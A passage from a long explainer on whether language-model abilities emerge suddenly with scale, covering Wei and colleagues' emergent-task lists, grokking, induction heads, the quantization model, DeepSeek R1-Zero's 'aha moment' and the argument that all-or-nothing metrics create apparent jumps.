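| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Answering questions in Persian | PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Reasoning about directions in a grid drawn in text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
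| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The required compute varies by a factor of about 100 between tasks, and it also varies between model families. LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for the arithmetic test, over four times as much as GPT-3. TruthfulQA selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which partly explains why no GPT-3 model did better than chance on it.

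Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, about a third of the total, and 58 as improving smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, often because scores were noisy or unrelated to model size. They acknowledged that the sorting involved judgement, because "near random" has no exact limit, and two of them had to agree on each task they called emergent. The paper is also inconsistent about a test on the periodic table, which it lists as improving smoothly but elsewhere uses as an example of an emergent task.

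"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" looked for a pattern in which tasks were emergent and found none. The share of emergent tasks was highest for analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was fairly low for arithmetic, even though arithmetic had supplied the first example of emergence, and performance on several simple arithmetic tests improved smoothly. Within MMLU, scores jumped most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

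Wei's longer list reaches 137 by adding 51 MMLU subjects, 7 other tasks and 12 prompting methods to the 67 BIG-bench tasks. These are far from 137 independent discoveries. Nearly a third of the list consists of 44 MMLU subjects that first appear in the largest Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters. The next smaller Chinchilla had 7 billion parameters and was trained with 66 times less compute. With no model in between, an ability that grew steadily over that range would look the same as one that appeared suddenly.

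### Methods that help only large models

Some techniques for getting better answers also seem to work only above a certain model size, and Wei and colleagues counted these as emergent too. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include intermediate steps and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting did no better than ordinary prompting for LaMDA on mathematical word problems until about 10^23 FLOP, or 68 billion parameters. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that the largest PaLM model used this method to solve 57% of GSM8K, a set of such problems.

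Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also seemed at first to help only large models. In the first experiment, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and improved only much larger ones. Later work showed that this threshold was specific to the first experiment's models and training method. Another group got the same benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI's InstructGPT added human feedback to the training, and human raters preferred a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to much larger models.

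The model size at which an ability appears varies widely. Training LaMDA models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" improved eight-digit addition from about 40 million parameters upwards, which is smaller than any GPT-3 model. Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true gave better-calibrated probabilities than the standard method, but only in its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

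Wei and colleagues had few explanations for why an ability would appear only above a certain model size. One is that a transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, one after another, so a problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers to be solved in one pass. Another is that a model with too few parameters cannot store all the facts that a quiz requires. Either limit could make a task impossible for small models, though a limit on memory would more naturally lead to a gradual rise as larger models store more facts.

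### Word in Context

Word in Context, in the bottom row of the table of tasks, tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better at any size than the 50% expected from guessing, despite strong results on other tasks.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggested that the architecture might be responsible. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it can't use the second sentence when it processes the first. A bidirectional model can use the text on both sides of a word, which seems helpful for comparing two passages. The researchers proposed training one at GPT-3's scale.

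Google's PaLM also processed text from left to right. The 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about the same compute as GPT-3, still failed, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with nearly nine times as much compute, scored well above chance. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing models from different companies. The larger model's result shows that the left-to-right architecture did not rule out the ability.

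The original diagnosis may still have been partly right. Before GPT-3, a model fine-tuned on this task, meaning that it was trained further on examples of it, had already scored 76%. PaLM's new ability was doing the task from a prompt alone. A large bidirectional model might have done this with less compute, but PaLM's success is no evidence either way. More generally, a lack of improvement across several model sizes did not mean that larger models would also fail, even when there was a plausible explanation for it.

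### What the paper itself conceded

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always appears at the same scale. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both had used more training compute. The likely reasons include better data, with more code and more languages, and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens. Nobody had tested these causes separately because doing so would have cost too much. Later models have continued to reach the same scores with less compute. A threshold such as 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for three-digit addition therefore applies to GPT-3 as it was trained, and other models may gain the ability with less compute or need more.

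They also checked whether small models were making progress that their scores didn't show, by measuring LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss fell with size even among models that scored close to chance, as it had for GPT-3's arithmetic. On three tasks in which the model writes its answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average loss fell for both right and wrong answers because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose.

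So the small models were improving in a way that the score did not measure. This raised the possibility that all-or-nothing metrics create the jumps, which others argued in full a year later. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation but called it incomplete, because scores that give partial credit showed the same jumps on the three writing tasks they tried, and because many emergent tasks were multiple-choice, with no long answer to get partly right. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing. A model gets no credit for raising the right option from third place to second. They also admitted that the loss curves gave no way to predict when a score would start to rise sharply.

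They expected larger models to manage some of the 45 flat tasks, which included sudoku and finding checkmate in one move. Models might never manage others, and an ability might also appear but stop improving well before it became useful.

### Many abilities, or one?

In 2023 Sheng Lu and colleagues asked whether emergent abilities were "just in-context learning", the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarizes the argument that larger models get predictably better at using such examples and, after instruction tuning, at following instructions. Jumps on a Persian quiz and a spelling puzzle might then have the same cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise breaks some of these abilities down into memory, knowledge of language and working out the task from the prompt, and recommends removing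 the examples from the prompt before claiming emergence.

In-context learning cannot fully explain why larger GPT-3 models were better at addition. OpenAI also tested the models, which had no instruction tuning, on two-digit addition without any solved examples. The model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 2.5%, the one with 13 billion scored 15%, and the one with 175 billion scored 77%. Solved examples raised the 13-billion model's score from 15% to 55%, but the largest model did better without examples than every smaller model did with them.

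*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or only recognizes one it saw in training, and suggested that the answer differs from task to task. The model could almost never unscramble words without examples, so it may have learned that task from the prompt.

Even where Lu and colleagues are right, the scores still jump, and a user who relied on tests of small models would be surprised. Their explanation mainly affects how many separate surprises to expect. If one general skill lies behind dozens of jumps, those jumps are largely a single event, and measuring that skill directly might give some warning of the next ones.

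### The physicist's meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to the word itself. In their field, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of a system, one that predicts its behaviour without the details underneath. An engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and velocity and ignore the individual molecules. Nothing has to happen suddenly. They list five conditions and require at least some of them:

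- adding more components produces a new internal organization;
- the system changes rapidly at a critical point, as in a phase transition, and the new state has its own simpler description;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them;
- it finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learns on one task carries over to different ones.

A jump in a test score does not establish any of these conditions, because the score measures a model's outputs and the conditions concern its internal workings. The comparison with phase transitions also has an important flaw. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines billions of parameters with a vast amount of human writing, and training adjusts every parameter individually. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place also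 improves abruptly, and nobody would call that emergence. The job that needs ten abilities, from the earlier debate about thresholds, is the same kind of case.

Krakauer and colleagues find better evidence of emergence in a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board that nobody had programmed into it. Wei and colleagues would not count this as an emergent ability, because it involved no increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there is only weak evidence that the model relies on it to choose moves.

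Wei and colleagues can reply that their definition of the term requires no internal reorganization. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the two meanings as related but distinct. That settles the dispute over the word, but Krakauer and colleagues are right that it may mislead people. Someone who reads that an ability "emerged" at 13 billion parameters may conclude that something inside the network reorganized at that size. The charts from 2020 to 2022 contain only the scores of finished models, often with large gaps between them. Finding out whether a network reorganizes requires looking inside it, preferably while it is learning.

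## 2021 to 2025: sudden learning within a single training run

Researchers who save copies of a single network as it trains can see when it acquires an ability and what changes inside it. On some tasks they have found abrupt learning, in which performance stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill gaps in tables similar to multiplication tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12 on a clock. One divided by two is 49, for example, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about order or size. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

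Power and colleagues trained a network that got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On unseen examples it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They named this late success "grokking". The loss on unseen examples rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which would have been a good reason to stop the run early.

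The improvement came very late but was not especially fast. If it began around step 100,000 and finished near step 1,000,000, it took up about nine tenths of the run and looks like a jump mainly on a logarithmic axis.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Grokking was typical when the network had barely enough training examples to work out the rule. With more examples, the scores on training and unseen examples rose roughly together. When the network trained on about 25–30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to success by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. Power and colleagues left it out of their most dramatic chart and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, to emphasize how late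 success can come. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

Grokking's long delay also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks, and experimenters can often create or remove it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where others had discovered it. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, and could cause it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs.

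### How one network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

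The trained network adds by rotation. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding b means turning by an angle proportional to b. To add a and b, it uses an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and does the following:

1. It converts the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them with the standard identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
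3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to score each c.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. For c = 37, a+b−c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of full turns. Its cosine is therefore 1, and the network needs no separate rule for wrapping around.

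The five values of k make the correct answer stand out. With only one value, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence about the networks they studied, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which other training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

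Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was in place at each point in the run. They calculated a "restricted loss" by keeping only the five frequencies in the output, and an "excluded loss" on the training examples by removing those frequencies and keeping the rest.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
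| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

At first the network memorizes the training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation it still gets those pairs right but relies increasingly on rotation, so removing the five frequencies does more damage. Rotation works with smaller weights than memorization, so weight decay favours it. During cleanup, weight decay shrinks what is left of the memorized answers. The score on unseen pairs jumps only then, after the network has already learned the general method.

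Measures like these, which change smoothly before a visible jump, are called progress measures. In this case they explain the jump but could not have been used to predict it, because calculating them requires the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traced the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on whichever random starting weights happen to be favourable.

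### Hidden progress on parities

The term "progress measure" comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, who studied an even simpler puzzle. The network sees a string of, say, 50 random bits. The answer depends on whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, and the network has to learn which three, out of 19,600 possible combinations. A guess with two correct positions and one wrong one does no better than chance, so the score doesn't show whether the network is getting closer.

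Most types of network still solved the puzzle. Their error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. Two results suggest that training was not just a random search that eventually found the solution by chance. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs on a small version of the puzzle did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, and the random choice of examples afterwards had little effect.

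Barak and colleagues showed instead that each training step tends to strengthen the weights for the relevant positions. In a simplified network with k relevant positions, starting from equal weights, the weight w for each relevant position follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

This is the feedback equation from the debate about an intelligence explosion, with an exponent of 2 when k is 3. The relevant weights speed up one another's growth, while the others stay the same on average. At first the many irrelevant weights affect the output more than the few relevant ones, and the answers are close to random. By the time the relevant weights are large enough to affect the score, they are growing very fast. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a long string and three or more relevant positions, the simplified network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all its training time.

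The loss showed the same plateau as the error rate, so an all-or-nothing metric did not cause the plateau. The largest change in any weight since the start of training was a better indicator of progress. It rose steadily during the plateau and distinguished real learning from training on noise. Unlike the restricted loss, it can be calculated without knowing the solution. It is much less clear whether anything as simple would work for a large language model, which learns many things at once.

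### Induction heads

Language models show abrupt learning too. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tracked 34 transformers through training and found a sudden change in every one with more than one layer. The change involved attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The tokens a head draws on are its attention pattern.

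Two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated sequence. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. If each word is one token in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", then "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". The second head, called the induction head, searches these records for the current token, "cat", finds it at "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. The model doesn't need to have seen the sequence in training, so the same procedure works on random symbols. After "7 K 2 Q 7", it makes K more likely.

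Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This measure includes any benefit from having more preceding text, not only the ability to pick up a task from examples. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, causing a bump in an otherwise smooth curve.

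The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, the model gave "Potter" a lower probability there, as expected if it was repeating the earlier pattern.

The improvement came early and ended at about the same level in large and small models, so comparing finished models of different sizes would not have revealed it. In large models it was over after the first 1–2% of training. Only one-layer models lacked it, because an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer.

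To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them. In-context learning then improved in one-layer models too, and improved earlier in deeper ones. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, based on as few as 15 saved copies per training run. They noted that something else, such as learning to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

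Later work partly filled the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance once all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads did little harm. These models therefore depended on induction heads for this task, but the result does not establish what caused the bump during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) calculated that the time induction heads take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes them take about four times as long.

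### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found a similar sequence in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. First some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Soon after, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

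They dated each change by finding the step t at which the slope of a measure f increased most:

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula picks out a training step even on a smooth curve, so it can show when a jump happened but not whether there was one. Better evidence is that the sharp changes occurred at about the same time with three random seeds and remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics. In 2026, researchers traced further sudden gains to attention patterns and examined the role of the random seed.

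Chen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for attention between grammatically related words, and these models never made the sudden gain in grammar. The penalty also keeps a model from using information that could help it in other ways, so the test shows that attention to these words matters, but not exactly why. Rewarding this attention throughout training helped at first but led to a worse model later, while suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000. They conclude that the grammatical pattern competes with other useful things the model could be learning.

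### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

Many separate jumps can average out to a smooth curve, as with the 100 skills described earlier. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how they could produce a power law in particular, given three assumptions. Knowledge comes in separate units, or "quanta", each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful ones first. And the frequency with which text requires each unit follows a power law, so the k-th most common is needed with probability

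p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each token depends on one unit, and that the loss on that token is b before the model learns the unit and a afterwards. After the model has learned the first n units, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that depend on the rest. Adding up p_k for every k above n gives a share proportional to n^−α, so

L_n − a ∝ n^−α

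The loss therefore follows a power law even though each unit is learned suddenly. If each unit uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. For the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found.

The exponent for training data is smaller. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a unit to learn it, rare units require much more data, and the number of units learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data. The loss above the floor then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same reasoning gives the same exponent for training steps. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), this scaling model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for steps.

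Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity puzzles like those of Barak and colleagues, mixed in one dataset. With α set to 0.4, the tenth puzzle appeared 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often than the first. A network learned each puzzle suddenly after a separate plateau, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

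Real text fits the idea less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many units. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough tiny jumps can look like any gradual improvement. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law for the frequency of subtasks, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

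### Broken power laws

When one measure has a large bend of its own, a single power law no longer fits. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is a measure such as the error, and x is the quantity that increases, such as model size, data or training steps. As x grows, y approaches the limit a, and b sets the overall height of the curve above that limit. On logarithmic axes, y − a falls with slope c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each additional break adds another factor of the same form.

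Unlike the quantization model, this formula describes a curve without explaining it. With enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone means little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested whether it could predict results left out of the fit. It predicted these more accurately than four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

Its limits were clear on four-digit addition. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on different numbers of examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each number. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed data up to 415 examples.

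The formula shows why if we set a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, d = 415 and f = 0.1, which makes a fairly sharp break. At half the break point, y is 0.9998, only 0.02% below its starting value. It falls to 0.87 at the break and 0.25 at twice the break point. Measurements from well before the break would have to be almost perfectly precise to give any warning. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

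### The DeepSeek "aha moment"

Reasoning models also prompted claims of sudden learning. These are language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without giving it human examples of how to reason. The model produced 16 answers to each question. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and for using the required format, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

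DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early account, gives the final figure as 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while checking its work. In one example, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

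At least one jump in the run had an external cause. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length jumped. Before the change, the model may have been running out of tokens on hard problems.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the self-checking was new. Two earlier studies had found it in the base models that other groups used to imitate R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek's own base model. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, and a fair number of its answers contained "wait", "Aha" or attempts to verify a result. R1-Zero checked its work more often, but its answers with self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

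Liu and colleagues offered another reason for the growing length of the answers, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The training method divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of an equally wrong 100-token answer, which favours long wrong answers. When they removed this bias in their own training runs, wrong answers did not keep getting longer.

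These results show that reinforcement learning did not create self-checking from nothing. They don't rule out a sudden increase in how often the model used it, which is what DeepSeek measured. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) concludes that reflection alone cannot define an aha moment, because a model can reflect before the training has had any effect. The frequency of the word "wait" is a poor measure of ability, and the rise in AIME accuracy is much better evidence that the model improved.

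This kind of reinforcement learning works only if the model already gets some answers right. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. When the model's success rate is 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, compared with 15% at a success rate of 1% and 81% at 10%. A rare but useful behaviour could therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, even though the base model was capable of it from the start.

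## 2023: the argument that the metric creates the jump

Wei and colleagues had thought that all-or-nothing metrics could explain only part of the jumps between small and large models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the idea much further, showing how a family of models that improves smoothly can appear to gain an ability suddenly. They tested this explanation on language and image models. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

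### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The explanation starts with a scaling law. Suppose that the average loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the model gives the correct token a probability of

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

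which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and that the metric is exact match, which gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

| Token accuracy (L = 1) | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
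| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Token accuracy roughly doubles from the first row to the last, while the exact-match rate on ten tokens rises from 0.1% to 90%.

To plot this against model size, suppose α is −0.5 and a model with 1 billion parameters gets half the tokens right.

| Parameters | Token accuracy | Exact match, L = 10 | Average wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
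| 100 million | 11% | almost 0 | 8.9 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 billion | 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 93% | 50% | 0.7 |

Token accuracy rises fastest at the start, while exact match stays near zero for the two smaller models and gains most at the end. A researcher who saw only the third column would probably conclude that the ability appeared at around 10 billion parameters.

On a logarithmic axis, requiring a longer answer shifts the curve toward larger models without making it steeper. In this example, the ten-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right by a factor of 100, so a model with 100 billion parameters gets ten tokens right as often as a model with 1 billion gets one. Longer answers therefore hide progress over a wider range of sizes. The steepness depends on α, and co-author Brando Miranda told AIhub that the formula can produce a sharp rise even for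 a single token.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The formula reproduces this jump only if α is about −0.93, whatever the length of the answer. That is a much steeper power law than the one Kaplan and colleagues had found for ordinary text, which had an exponent of only 0.076. On this account, the loss on arithmetic answers was falling much faster than the loss on text in general, and a forecaster who knew only the general scaling law would still have missed the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration, and their argument requires only that the loss on the task itself fall smoothly.

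On multiple-choice questions, the score depends on which option the model gives the highest probability. With two options, a model scores nothing while its probability for the right one climbs from 0.30 to 0.49, then gets full marks at 0.51. The Brier score, a measure of error, changes gradually. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues define it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one, so here it falls from 0.49 to 0.26 and then 0.24. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) offers the analogy of an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. A benchmark averages over many questions, however, so its score jumps only if the right answer becomes the most probable option on many of them at similar model sizes.

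Small tests can make a plateau look flatter than it is. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. A test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including even one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers had often tested too few large models to see the shape of the rise.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

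Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 family models that outside researchers could use in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model makes only substitutions, the expected distance for an answer of L tokens is L(1 − p), where p is the accuracy per token, so the distance falls linearly as accuracy rises.

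The models showed the familiar jump on four- and five-digit answers when scored by exact match, but the same answers improved gradually with model size when scored by edit distance. Additional test problems showed that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

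*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) disputes how smooth these curves are. Some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and the 2023 paper doesn't test statistically how well its formula fits the data. It also plots the results from the larger test set on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Four models are weak evidence for a smooth curve, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. The finding that small models had some ability is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

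### The BIG-bench tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for several other models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because outside researchers could not query those models. They reasoned that a real sudden gain should appear under every reasonable metric, while one created by the scoring should appear only under certain metrics. They calculated the emergence score, their name for breakthroughness, for BIG-bench results under 39 preferred metrics. At most 5 of the 39 showed any possible emergent ability. In Wei's hand-sorted list, emergent BIG-bench abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

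That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. The cut-off in the other analysis is also debatable. Berti and colleagues report that a result counted as emergent only if its breakthroughness score exceeded 100, and they argue that scores between 20 and 100 may also qualify. GPT-3's two-digit addition scores about 33, so it would not have counted, although it is one of the clearest jumps on record.

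Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which could give about 88,000 combinations, though they put the number near a million. With so many curves, a few would look sudden by chance.

BIG-bench includes the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so here the researchers could change the metric directly. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump in multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score. Berti and colleagues note that one of the tasks, on Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

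A more serious objection, from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), is that a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the task. With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them, including the wrong ones. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question does best by giving each option 25%, which scores 0.75. If it puts all its probability on one option at random, it scores 1.5 on average. The score can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model becomes less overconfident. Wei and colleagues had seen larger LaMDA models give less extreme probabilities in this way. A smooth improvement in the Brier score is evidence of gradual learning only once the score is better than a model would get by giving every option equal probability.

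The probability of the right answer alone has a similar weakness, because a model can get better at predicting the wording of every option without getting better at choosing between them. Accuracy rose sharply on the breakthrough tasks in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* as the losses on the right and wrong options began to diverge. The same pattern had appeared in the earlier LaMDA tests.

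### Creating jumps in image models

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models, where they knew of no reported sudden gains.

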